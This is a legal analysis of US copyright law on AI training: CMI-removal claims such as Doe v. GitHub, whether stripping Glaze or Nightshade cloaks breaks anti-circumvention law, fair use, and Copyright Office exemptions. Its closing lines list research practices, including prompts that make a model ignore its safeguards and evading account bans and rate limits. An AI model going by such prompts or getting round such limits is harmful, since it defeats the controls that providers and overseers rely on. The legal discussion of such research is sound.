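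Rakoff's view has since gained support. The Southern District of New York (2025) found standing in April in the related suits by The New York Times, the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The Daily News group and the Center stated valid removal claims against OpenAI, but The Times did not. Judge Stein wrote that opinion and applied it to Ziff Davis's case in December. The Ninth Circuit found standing in Doe v. GitHub in September 2026.

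On 4 December 2026, the Second Circuit threw out a ruling that two publishers lacked standing to sue OpenAI, according to *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (McDermott, 2026). This is almost certainly the Raw Story case, because ChatGPT Is Eating the World's page tracking that appeal, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation Raw Story Media*, lists the same question about standing. The publishers now return to the trial court, where they still have to prove removal and knowledge.

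### Distributing stripped copies

Ziff Davis also claims that OpenAI distributed copies without CMI. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only displays text, which isn't distribution. Stein agreed that distribution requires a sale or a transfer of ownership. But OpenAI's terms of use purport to transfer ownership of ChatGPT's output to the user, and he found that enough to let the claim proceed at this early stage.

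The other part of the claim is more relevant to datasets. OpenAI published a sample of its WebText training data on GitHub, under a licence that let anyone copy, modify and sell it. Ziff Davis alleges that the sample contains the full text of hundreds of its articles, without copyright management information (CMI).

LAION-5B lists the addresses of images and doesn't contain the images themselves, so its publishers would have a good argument that they haven't distributed copies of any pictures. A company that shares a folder of downloaded, re-encoded pictures couldn't argue that, but the artist would still have to show that the company knew someone had removed copyright management information (CMI) from the pictures.

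### Doe v. GitHub

The most important appeals court ruling so far is about code. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects, many of them under open-source licences that let anyone reuse the code if they keep the author's name and copyright notice. GitHub's Copilot assistant uses a model trained on those projects. Several anonymous programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes produced nearly word-for-word copies of their code without the notices.

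The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the programmers' section 1202 claim on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the court that, by the programmers' own allegations, Copilot creates new works that never contained copyright management information (CMI) and doesn't "remove or alter" CMI from a copy of an existing work. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the resulting rule that a plaintiff must allege that the defendant removed or altered CMI on copies of existing protected works, and can't rely only on a similar or derivative work that lacks it. Similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that CMI was removed.

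An illustrator therefore can't claim that generating a picture in her style without her tag counts as removing the tag, because the new picture never had one.

But the court didn't decide whether deleting CMI from the training copies breaks the law. The programmers raised that "input" theory on appeal, and the court refused to consider it because they had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they hadn't given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it. CCIA, a technology industry group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, overstated the decision when it said the ruling "saves AI training". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also filed a brief, described it more accurately in Mullin (2026), *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcoming it as a refusal to stretch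 a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

The decision may even help artists whose tags disappear during data preparation. Someone who downloads an illustrator's file and saves it again without her Data Mining field has copied an existing work and removed information from it, which is much closer to the court's description of a violation than anything Copilot did.

The lyrics case against Anthropic may test this. Anthropic told the trial court about the GitHub decision the day after it came out. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that the judge was due to hear both sides' motions on 21 October. The publishers' allegation about the choice of extraction program concerns how Anthropic prepared its data, so the part of the GitHub decision about new works shouldn't defeat it. Anthropic can still argue that because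 its training was fair use, the removal furthered no infringement.

Visual artists have so far done less well than publishers. In August 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action by a Los Angeles 3D artist who accused Meta of removing CMI from art used to train AI. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that the judge allowed the artist to revise the complaint, so the case hasn't settled whether such a claim can succeed.

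### Contract claims

A website's terms can also forbid scraping or AI training, and a claim for breach of contract doesn't require a lock or CMI. The GitHub programmers still have two contract claims based on their licences. Developers usually respond that federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", such state-law claims. That argument defeated Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment. But Crowell & Moring's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a California federal court held that Reddit's contract and tort claims against Anthropic over training were not preempted. Another judge of the same court had mostly found preemption in X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a dispute over scraping public posts. An artist also has to show that the scraper agreed to her terms, which is easier when visitors must accept them to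 create an account than when a bot downloads a picture with a tag in it.

### Could a perturbation be CMI?

If section 1202 protects a tag, an artist might argue that it also protects her Glaze cloak. CMI includes symbols that refer to terms of use, and she could say that the cloak's pixel pattern is such a symbol, because a detector can recognise it and anyone could then infer from her use of an anti-AI tool that she objects to training. Removing a cloak with LightShed is certainly intentional, so her claim would avoid the problem in Stevens.

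This is hard to accept. A cloak doesn't identify the artist or her picture, and it doesn't state or point to any terms. Someone who detects it learns only which program she used. Glaze also computes the pattern to mislead a model's feature extractor, so the pattern would look the same whether or not anyone read it as a message. Nightshade fits even less well as a notice, since its makers designed the altered pictures to pass through a developer's checks undetected, and it works only if they do.

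Unlike a cloak, an invisible watermark that encoded the owner's name or a link to her terms would count as CMI, because the statute lists that information. A future version of Glaze could include such a watermark. Removing the cloak might then remove the watermark too, but only the watermark would count as CMI. Until a tool includes one, an artist who wants to use section 1202 needs a written notice in the file alongside the cloak, and a claim about the cloak itself has to rest on section 1201.

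## Would removing Glaze or Nightshade break US anti-circumvention law?

Removing Glaze or Nightshade probably doesn't break US anti-circumvention law, at least for the person who removes them, though no court appears to have ruled on the question. Section 1201 bans getting past an access control, but anyone can open a Glazed picture, so it is hard to say what access Glaze controls. People who make or sell removal programs face more risk, because in 2006 a New York judge stopped a company from selling devices that removed a similar protection from films. However, no appeals court reviewed that ruling, and it only partly fits Glaze.

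### Glaze and Nightshade in court so far

Andersen v. Stability AI, a class action that artists filed in January 2023 against companies behind AI image generators, is the obvious place to look for a circumvention claim. One of the plaintiffs is Karla Ortiz, whose paintings the Glaze team used when it tested the IMPRESS removal method. The first complaint, *Class Action Complaint* (Andersen, McKernan and Ortiz, 2023), alleged a violation of the whole DMCA chapter, "17 U.S.C. §§ 1201–1205", which includes the ban on circumvention in section 1201. However, Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023) explains that the artists' DMCA claims centred on the removal of copyright management information (CMI), which falls under section 1202.

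The amended complaint also relied only on section 1202 for its DMCA claims. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California permanently dismissed those claims in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), partly because the artists hadn't alleged that any output was identical to one of their pictures. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the remaining claims are for copyright infringement and, against Midjourney only, federal trademark violations. The next major hearing is on 29 September 2027. The LAION datasets in the case also predate Glaze, so most of the pictures probably had no cloak to remove.

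The tools did come up in a side dispute over whether Ben Zhao, the Chicago professor who leads the Glaze project, could examine the companies' source code and training data as the artists' expert. The companies objected that his tools "sabotage the training of text-to-image models". In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros sided with the companies in *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She found that Zhao was "in functional competition" with them because he develops tools that attack their models. Orrick upheld her order that August in the same court's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), but noted that Zhao could still testify.

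Neither judge was considering section 1201, but future defendants may still quote them, because a tool that attacks someone else's product doesn't sound much like a lock on the artist's own work.

The artists argued that Zhao would gain nothing from the confidential material because he couldn't tell from source code or training data whether a company had "detected and removed" Nightshaded pictures. If that is right, an artist will find it hard to prove that anyone removed the cloak from her work.

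Circumvention claims against AI companies have so far been about other kinds of protection. *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* (Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues, 2026) lists log-ins, paywalls, CAPTCHAs and rate limits.

### The Glaze team's suggestion

The idea that section 1201 might cover Glaze comes from its makers. In their reply to the IMPRESS paper, Shan and colleagues wrote that using Glaze to prevent unauthorised training "likely qualifies as an explicit statement of 'opt-out'" and as a measure to control access to a copyrighted work. They called it "an interesting legal question" whether section 1201 applies to Glaze and attempts to defeat it, but didn't say that removing Glaze is illegal.

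Computer scientists made this remark briefly at the end of a technical paper. Their description of section 1201 comes from a law firm's web page about removing copyright management information, which is a different subject. Their point about opting out doesn't help them much, because Stein distinguished ignoring a request from circumvention in his "keep off the grass" ruling, and a Glazed file has no label stating the request. Their remaining point is about access.

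Spelled out in full, the argument that a developer breaks the law by cleaning a Glazed picture has four premises:

1. The cloak is a technological measure.
2. The cloak effectively controls access to a copyrighted work.
3. Cleaning the picture removes or impairs the cloak.
4. The copyright owner didn't authorise the cleaning.

The developer is liable only if all four are true.

### Is a cloak a technological measure?

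The law doesn't define "technological measure", but a cloak seems to fit the ordinary meaning of the term, because it is technical and the artist uses it to prevent something she hasn't allowed.

The main objection comes from the consumer electronics industry, which argued in 2006 that section 1201 protects only "active" measures, which work by themselves, and not "passive" ones, which depend on how a device responds. The trade magazine TWICE quoted Gary Shapiro, then head of the industry's trade association, as saying that "passive analog measures that distort video signals are not technical protection measures". Band (2006), in *Brief Amici Curiae of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, made the same argument for a group of technology and library associations. He relied on the "no mandate" rule in section 1201(c)(3) and argued that, without this distinction, manufacturers would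 have to obey a great many signals, some of which might conflict.

A cloak does better on this test than an opt-out signal. Band objects that a digital device can ignore a mere "flag" and still work normally, whereas a cloak disrupts ordinary training even if the developer doesn't know about Glaze. The cloak exploits a weakness in the model's feature extractor and has little effect on a model without that weakness, but a court would probably still accept it as a technological measure of some kind.

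### Does it control access?

This is the weakest premise. Nobody needs a key, a password or any other process to see or download a Glazed picture.

An artist's best answer is that people access a picture by looking at it, but a model accesses it by extracting its features, and the cloak keeps the model from extracting them accurately. The New York ruling on SearchGuard gives this argument some support, because the court accepted that a measure can block bots while letting people in.

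But SearchGuard withholds the search results until a browser passes its test, whereas a scraper that requests a Glazed picture gets the same complete file as everyone else. Glaze is therefore closer to the Emmerich case, in which the newspaper lost because its server had already sent the bot the full article.

Glaze also offers no approved way in, whereas a licensed DVD player has keys and an ordinary browser can answer Google's challenge.

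Two trial court rulings on other technologies also count against her. In Hattler v. Ashton (2017), cited in Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, a California court said the ban on circumventing access controls shouldn't cover technology that lets people see a work but restricts copying. In the 2006 New York case, the judge said a signal that spoiled recordings of a film, but didn't affect viewing it, wasn't an access control.

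Even if courts accepted the idea of machine access, it isn't clear that Glaze blocks access to anything copyright protects. Captioning models can generally still identify what is in a Glazed picture. Glaze mainly hides the style, which copyright does not protect.

Nightshade fits the access theory even less well. It mainly teaches a model something false about dogs, rather than keeping the model from the artist's dog picture. Users notice the damage when they later ask the model for a dog, and they may have no interest in her work.

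### Could cleaning count as descrambling?

The artist's lawyer could try to get around this by arguing that the protected work is the unaltered picture, which only the artist has seen, and that the posted version is a scrambled copy. The statute gives descrambling "a scrambled work" as an example of circumvention. LightShed's project page could help this argument, because it describes the program as restoring an image to "its original, unprotected form".

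But copyright protects what the artist drew, and anyone who looks at the posted picture can see all of it. Glaze is designed to make its changes hard to notice, so the posted picture and the original are the same work for copyright purposes. By contrast, someone without a decoder can't watch a scrambled broadcast properly. Descrambling is also only an example of how someone might defeat an access control, so the artist would still have to show that there was one.

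Even if a court treated the unaltered picture as a separate thing, cleaning the cloaked picture would differ from descrambling a broadcast. A scrambled broadcast contains the whole programme, which the right decoder can restore. A cleaning program has no such decoder, so it estimates the original pixels, and a general-purpose image model can produce a picture further from the original than the cloaked one was.

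This theory would also be too broad. A photographer might post a small copy of a photograph and keep the full-size file private. If estimating an unpublished original were circumvention, then using software to sharpen and enlarge the small copy would be too, and a court is unlikely to accept that.

The descrambling argument gets stronger as the cloak becomes more visible, because a strong enough cloak could hide part of the drawing from people too, which would be more like scrambling. But the artist would then lose the clean public display that made Glaze attractive, and there would still be no approved way to unscramble the picture.

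### Removal and permission

The last two premises are much easier for the artist. "Remove" and "impair" naturally describe what LightShed does to a cloak. TU Darmstadt, one of the universities behind LightShed, said in its press release *Light in the darkness* (2025) that it is "capable of circumventing modern image protection tools". The university was using everyday language, not making a legal admission, but a plaintiff would certainly quote it.

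Running a protected picture through a general-purpose image model seems to count as removing the cloak, since the developer gets back much the same picture without the protection. The developer could object that the model redraws the whole picture, so the result is a new image that never had a cloak, but that argument seems too clever.

Posting a picture gives people permission to look at it, but under the Second Circuit's reasoning on DVDs, it doesn't authorize them to defeat a protection. The artist also avoids the problem Google had with SearchGuard, because she usually owns the copyright and runs Glaze herself.

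The developer's best objection is that it had permission from another source. The artist may have released the picture under an open licence that allows adaptations, or agreed to a hosting site's terms that let the site and its partners process uploads. If she drew the picture on commission, her client may own the copyright. These facts would defeat some artists' claims but not the argument in general.

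An artist suing in federal court must also show a concrete injury. Vandevelde and colleagues argue that many AI scraping claims may fail this requirement, because liability for getting past an access control doesn't depend on infringement. An illustrator could point to commissions she lost to AI imitations. That financial loss is real, but the imitations may be lawful competition if they copy only her style.

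### The closest precedent: Macrovision v. Sima

If the cloak isn't an access control, it might still meet the looser definition of a copy control, which only has to limit the exercise of one of the copyright owner's rights.

The closest case is *Macrovision v. Sima Products Corp* (Owen, 2006). Macrovision licensed a protection called Analog Copy Protection (ACP) to film companies. Band explains that small "trigger bits" on a DVD caused the player to distort its analogue output. The picture still looked normal on many televisions, but a videotape recording of the same output was so degraded that it was "unwatchable", according to Owen.

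Sima sold devices, such as CopyThis! and GoDVD, that converted the player's output to digital form. ACP disappeared during the conversion. The devices could then convert the picture back to an analogue signal that a video recorder could tape properly.

Judge Richard Owen barred Sima from selling the devices in April 2006 while the lawsuit continued. He first relied on section 1201(a)(2), which bans tools for defeating access controls. Sima asked him to reconsider, arguing that this was the wrong provision. In a second order that May, Owen (2006) agreed, writing that ACP didn't meet the definition of an access control, but he kept the injunction under section 1201(b), which bans tools for defeating copy controls.

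Owen reasoned that ACP ordinarily hinders people from making videotape copies, and that copying is one of the copyright owner's rights. He also asked why Sima would need to make devices that circumvent ACP if ACP weren't effective.

Sima appealed, but the companies settled before the appeals court ruled. EFF, a digital rights group that had signed the brief supporting Sima, says the settlement left open whether section 1201 protects Macrovision's signals. The precedent is therefore one trial judge's view, given in two short orders at a preliminary stage of the case.

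### How well Macrovision fits Glaze

Both protections leave viewing mostly intact but spoil the output of a particular kind of machine. Processing that has other uses can also remove either one. Owen accepted that a protection can qualify as a copy control even if viewers need no key. Glaze requires no key for viewing, which is why the argument that it controls access fails.

Band's main criticism of the ruling was that a bad copy is still a copy. ACP didn't stop a recorder from taping a film, and a film studio would surely say that even a poor tape infringed its copyright. This is a fair point, but Owen's reading is also defensible, because the statute covers a measure that "limits" copying, and making every tape unwatchable limits copying in practice.

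Glaze has a bigger problem, because it spoils later imitations of the artist's style rather than the copy that the scraper makes. The downloaded picture looks just as good as the one on the artist's page, and anyone can print or share it. An artist has no exclusive right over her style, and AI companies already make this kind of argument about their models' outputs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that the three companies say the outputs in that case copy only a photographic "look". If they are right, a measure that spoils such outputs doesn't limit a right under copyright.

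An artist could try to connect the cloak to copying in two ways. The first is deterrence. Developers have to copy pictures to train on them, so they may copy fewer if they fear cloaks. Communications of the ACM reports that Zhao sees Nightshade as a more aggressive form of copyright protection that makes training on unlicensed work too risky.

This kind of deterrence probably isn't enough to count as a copy control, because a scraper that doesn't know about the cloak copies the picture as usual. Band also warned that treating anything that discourages copying as a copy control would have odd results. A book's binding slows photocopying and distorts the text near the spine, so on that view, he argued, section 1201 would ban the page-turning scanners that libraries use to digitise their collections.

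The other way is to say that the trained model is itself a copy. The artists in Andersen argue that Stable Diffusion contains their pictures in mathematical form and can sometimes reproduce training images. Orrick let this theory go ahead in 2024, holding that storage in a different form didn't rule out the claim at that stage. If the theory succeeds, a cloak could spoil the copy inside the model much as ACP spoiled the copy on the tape.

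This is probably the artist's best argument under section 1201, but it needs evidence that doesn't seem to exist yet. Glaze's makers tested whether it disrupts imitations of an artist's style. The artist would have to show that Glaze also stops a model from storing or reproducing particular pictures.

### Why Congress wrote a special rule for video recorders

Section 1201(k) also weakens the Macrovision analogy. It requires analogue video recorders to respond to signals such as colorstripe, and law professor Wendy Seltzer describes it as requiring "Macrovision compliance in analog video recorders". Owen's injunction didn't rest on this rule, which doesn't apply to digital devices.

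Band argued that ACP worked only because of section 1201(k). He wrote that manufacturers could easily have redesigned their recorders so that the distortion had no effect, but that the law prevented them. No similar law requires an image model to remain vulnerable to Glaze.

As with opt-out signals, the separate rule for recorders suggests that the law doesn't otherwise ban failing to respond to a protection. Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said in 1998 that the rule shouldn't become a precedent for dictating technical standards to the software industry. One senator's remarks don't bind a court, but they would help an AI company make its case.

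### Who could be liable for removal tools

If a court nonetheless decided that a cloak is a copy control, the risk under section 1201 would fall on whoever made or supplied the removal program, not on someone who only used it.

LightShed would be hard to defend, leaving aside any exemption for research, because its makers designed it to remove these protections. A business that advertised a "de-Glazing" service would be even harder to defend. The supplier of a general-purpose image model would probably not be liable, because the model has many other uses and nobody designed it to remove these protections. This leaves a large gap in the rule, since general-purpose models have worked very well against some other protection tools.

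Adding useful features to a removal tool might not exempt it from the ban. Some of Sima's devices could also adjust colours and convert between video formats. Owen was unimpressed because the devices didn't need to defeat ACP to do those things, and Sima could have used a licensed chip that recognised ACP. A data-cleaning package with a dedicated Glaze remover could have the same problem, particularly since the ban covers any "component, or part" of a product. If an AI company wrote a remover for its own use, it is unsettled whether that would count as "manufacture".

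Macrovision sued as the maker of the copy protection, although it didn't own the films. In theory, the Glaze team could likewise sue the maker of a removal tool. But the court found that Macrovision would lose goodwill because its business depended on preventing copying. The Glaze team's research relies on grants, so it might struggle to show a comparable injury, and an artist would be a more natural plaintiff.

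### Cleaning, resizing and tolerant training

What a developer risks depends on how it deals with the cloak, and on how a court classifies the cloak. If the cloak is neither an access control nor a copy control, which seems most likely, section 1201 doesn't apply to any of these acts. Otherwise, the position would be roughly this:

| What the developer does | If the cloak is an access control | If the cloak is a copy control |
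|---|---|---|
| Runs a purpose-built remover | The developer and the tool's maker are both at risk | The tool's maker is at risk |
| Cleans pictures with a general-purpose image model | The developer is at risk | Probably nobody is, unless someone markets the model for this |
| Resizes and compresses every picture | The developer might be at risk, even without knowing about the cloak | Probably nobody is |
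| Trains a model that tolerates cloaks | Probably nobody is, because the cloak stays in place | Probably nobody is, though software sold for this purpose is less certain |

Routine resizing is the most awkward case because the definition of circumventing an access control, read literally, covers accidents. A company could therefore break the law with an ordinary image-processing step that happens to weaken cloaks. Section 1203 lets a judge reduce the damages if the company had no reason to know it was violating the law, but the company would still have violated the law.

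That reading would apply far beyond AI. Social networks compress the pictures people upload, and phones shrink pictures to fit their screens. If weakening a cloak by accident were circumvention, these ordinary steps might need the artist's permission too. A judge could avoid this result by holding that the cloak isn't an access control.

The rules on copy controls handle accidental removal better because they depend on a tool's purpose. Band feared that Owen's ruling would ban any device that happened to erase a protection while digitising a signal. But Sima advertised that its devices could defeat copy protection, while a tool like img2dataset resizes pictures for reasons unrelated to Glaze.

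A developer might choose to shrink pictures to 256 pixels because doing so weakens cloaks. If the cloak were an access control, internal messages about that choice would make it very hard to call the removal accidental. But the developer's motive wouldn't turn ordinary resizing software into an illegal tool if the cloak were only a copy control.

Training a model to tolerate cloaks is legally safer because it doesn't change the picture. Band quotes a 2005 book by the lawyers Bruce Joseph and Scott Bain, which says that "circumvention is not the same thing as nonresponse". A newer model might fail to respond to Glaze because it has a different feature extractor. It is harder to call it nonresponse when a developer Glazes pictures itself and trains the model on them to resist the effect. An artist could argue that the developer is deliberately trying to "avoid" or "bypass" the cloak. But the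 cloak is still in the file, and under Stein's test a developer circumvents a measure only by doing something that disables or voids it.

### Combining a cloak with a lock

An artist could improve her legal position by adding an access barrier. For example, she might post a Glazed picture publicly and keep the clean file behind a log-in page for clients and licensed AI companies. Someone who broke through the log-in to get the clean file would be circumventing an access control in the ordinary sense.

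But a developer who uses LightShed to clean the public copy doesn't bypass the log-in, so the log-in doesn't help her there. The public copy could even weaken her claim against someone who did break in, because that person could cite *Lexmark* and argue that the same drawing was already open to everyone. Her claim would be stronger if the public version were smaller or cropped, because the locked file would then contain more of her drawing than the public one.

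The artist could also put a bot check in front of her Glazed picture. If other courts follow the New York SearchGuard ruling, she could base her claim against a disguised scraper on the bot check, without having to prove anything about the cloak. The cloak would remain as a backup against scrapers that got through.

A website could also send clean pictures to people and cloaked ones to suspected bots. Spawning's Kudurru, a related tool, acts when a scraper tries to download an image from a protected site, according to Communications of the ACM. A scraper that posed as a person to get the clean picture would be in much the same position as SerpApi. One that accepted the cloaked picture and cleaned it afterwards would have a better defence, because it would not have bypassed the site's check.

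A future tool might also generate each cloak from a secret key, so that licensed software could subtract the cloak exactly. The artist would then have an authorised process for removing it, which Glaze and Nightshade don't provide, and cleaning a picture without the key would look more like descrambling. She would still have to explain what the key gives access to, since people could see her whole picture without it.

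## Do fair use or research exemptions excuse circumvention in the United States?

Fair use probably doesn't excuse someone who circumvents an access control, and the research exemptions are narrow. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but section 1201 makes circumvention a separate violation. A developer could therefore win on fair use and still owe damages for circumventing an access control to get an artist's pictures. The result may depend on where the artist sues, because appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention has to be connected to an infringement.

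### A defence to a different claim

When a defendant claims fair use, the court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, courts favour "transformative" uses, which do something new with a work instead of replacing it.

Section 1201(c)(1) provides that nothing in section 1201 affects "rights, remedies, limitations, or defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use". In Universal v. Corley, the case about the DVD-decrypting program DeCSS, Corley's side argued that this allows people to decrypt a film if they then make fair use of it. The Second Circuit instead read the provision as preserving fair use only for infringement claims, because the DMCA targets people who break through "digital walls", whatever they do with the material afterwards.

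Corley's side also argued that the Constitution protects fair use. The court answered that fair use has never guaranteed anyone a copy in the original format or by their preferred method. A critic could still quote a film's dialogue or record the screen with a camcorder. Similarly, an AI developer's staff could take screenshots of any picture they can see, but collecting millions that way would require a bot that gets past the same barrier. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to section 1201 as a whole in Green v. Department of Justice.

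The AI music companies have a better argument about fair use, but it only covers copy controls. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* describes the brief that Suno and Udio filed in the Yout appeal. The companies argue that Congress deliberately left people free to defeat copy controls, because copying can be fair use and a ban would have let copyright owners prohibit fair uses too. The brief relies on the U.S. Copyright Office's 1998 summary of the DMCA, which does give that reason. But the summary also says that fair use is no defence to gaining unauthorised access, so it will help the record companies if YouTube's cipher turns out to be an access control.

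Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes wide access to authors' work, thinks AI training is generally fair use and that using section 1201 to shut it down is a misuse of the law. It also cites GitHub's warning that a broad view of circumvention could threaten ad blockers, screen readers and web archiving, including the archiving of evidence of human rights abuses. These are good reasons to read "access control" narrowly, but weaker reasons to add a fair use defence that the statute doesn't mention.

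### Does circumvention need a link to infringement?

The Federal Circuit limited section 1201 in another way in Chamberlain v. Skylink. Skylink's universal remote control worked with Chamberlain's garage door openers, which ran copyrighted software. Homeowners who used the remote didn't infringe copyright, because they had bought the opener and were allowed to run its software.

The court held that a plaintiff must show a reasonable relationship between the circumvention and a right that copyright protects. Lawyers call this relationship an "infringement nexus". Without this requirement, the court reasoned, a company could put a trivial lock on a copyrighted work and take away the public's right to make fair use of it.

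The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in MDY v. Blizzard (2010), a case about a World of Warcraft bot. It noted that the rules on copy controls protect "a right of a copyright owner", while the rules on access controls protect "a work". The court concluded from this difference that Congress had created a new right to prevent circumvention of access controls, whether or not anyone infringes. It also noted that the statute's examples of circumvention, descrambling and decrypting, aren't necessarily infringements.

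The Ninth Circuit's reading fits the statute's wording better, though the concern in Chamberlain about trivial locks is valid. Both courts expressly left open whether fair use could itself be a defence to circumvention, so a developer can still raise it, even in California.

MDY carries more weight than Chamberlain in AI cases because it binds every federal trial judge in California, where many AI companies are headquartered. Chamberlain came from the Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent appeals and was applying Seventh Circuit law.

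The question is undecided in New York. SerpApi (2026) argued in its motion to dismiss Reddit's lawsuit that Reddit's claims lacked an infringement nexus. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge declined to choose between the two sides of the split because Reddit's allegations would satisfy even the stricter rule. That ruling came before any decision on fair use, so it doesn't show whether the nexus would still exist if the defendant's copying turned out to be lawful.

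### One developer under both rules

Suppose the illustrator puts a bot check in front of 400 pictures on her website, and a court accepts that the check is an access control. A developer disguises its scraper as a human visitor, downloads all 400 pictures and trains an image generator on them. She sues for infringement and circumvention, and the court holds that the copying was fair use.

Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, she can still win the circumvention claim. If the court counts each download as one act, statutory damages would be between $80,000 and $1 million. The developer's best remaining argument would be that fair use is a defence to circumvention.

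Under the Federal Circuit's rule, she would probably lose both claims, because the circumvention led only to lawful copying. She could try to connect the circumvention to some other infringement, for example if the generator reproduced her pictures for users or the developer kept a permanent library of them for other purposes.

Suppose the pictures have only a Glaze cloak instead of a bot check, and the developer removes the cloak before training. If the cloak is an access control, which is unlikely, the results are the same as for the bot check. If it is a copy control, then under either rule the developer isn't liable under section 1201 for removing it, so a finding of fair use ends the case against the developer.

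The supplier of the cleaning program would have a harder time relying on that finding. In 321 Studios v. MGM (2004), a California trial court held that customers' fair uses didn't excuse a company that sold DVD-copying software. A program could therefore be illegal to sell even if every buyer used it lawfully.

### Is AI training fair use?

In June 2025, two California trial judges ruled for AI companies on training, within days of each other. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was highly transformative and a fair use. But he found that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

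In Kadrey, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors had produced little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more competing authors. Chhabria's theory would help an illustrator who can show that she is losing commissions to imitations, even ones that copy only her style.

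Thomson Reuters v. Ross had the opposite outcome. Ross Intelligence trained a legal research tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. ABA Journal's *Copyright Law* reports that Judge Stephanos Bibas found in February 2025 that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that this wasn't fair use.

The Third Circuit ruled against Ross in 2026 but stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers still expect other litigants to test its reasoning in pending AI cases. *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) notes that the headnotes involved little creativity and that Ross competed more directly with Westlaw than a chatbot competes with a novelist. An illustrator's pictures are much more creative than headnotes,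 which helps her, but an image generator is also more transformative than Ross's tool was.

Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the question was still unsettled in late November 2026. The next big ruling may come in the New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which has reached summary judgment, the stage when a judge can decide a case on the evidence without a trial. Library groups filed a brief in the case in October, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *ARL Weekly News Roundup* (2026).

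None of these rulings decided a circumvention claim, but circumvention could still affect fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office said in its 2025 report on training that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should count against a fair use defence without being decisive. If courts agree, a developer that circumvents an access control would risk damages under section 1201 and weaken its defence to infringement.

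### Exemptions every three years

Congress anticipated that access controls might block lawful uses, so it set up a process for temporary exemptions. Every three years, people can petition for permission to circumvent access controls on a particular class of works. They have to show that the ban on circumvention is hindering lawful uses, or is likely to. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, consults the Commerce Department and makes recommendations to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts the final rule.

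The U.S. Copyright Office stresses that only Congress, not this process, can create exemptions from the bans on circumvention tools. Someone with permission to break a lock may therefore have trouble finding anyone who can lawfully supply the tools to do it.

Two current exemptions are for text and data mining, one for electronic books and other literary works and one for films. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026), they cover researchers affiliated with nonprofit colleges and universities, and students and staff working under their direction, for scholarly research and teaching. The researchers must obtain their copies legally and keep them secure, according to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

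Authors Alliance and Library Copyright Alliance's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) notes that the exemption for literary works also excludes collections that publishers already license for mining. The petition says that researchers at institutions including Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago and Dartmouth rely on the exemption or have sought guidance on using it.

Building AI training sets can fall within these exemptions. The Copyright Office confirmed this in its October 2026 notice, in reply to the Association of American Publishers (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*). But the exemptions don't cover drawings or photographs, so they don't help with an illustrator's work. They also don't cover AI companies, or an independent nonprofit that collects data without a university researcher in charge.

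An AI company could petition the U.S. Copyright Office for an exemption, but it would have to persuade the office that training is a lawful use, which courts haven't settled. The deadline for the current round has also passed. The office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives it as 24 August 2026. The office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and intends to recommend renewing all of them except the one for medical device repair, which it will consider afresh. The renewed exemptions, including the two for text and data mining, would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

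The office also received 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions, which it grouped into ten classes. Those that Gayed names concern subjects such as captioning, smart televisions, video games and repair, not protections against AI training. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March 2027.

### What AI safety researchers may do

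In 2024 the Copyright Office considered an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, which would have covered people who test models for problems such as bias and harmful output. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the office refused. But it did so partly because many common research methods don't violate section 1201.

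The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists three examples from the decision:

- using prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- opening a new account after the provider has banned the old one;
- getting around limits on how many requests a user can make in a given time.

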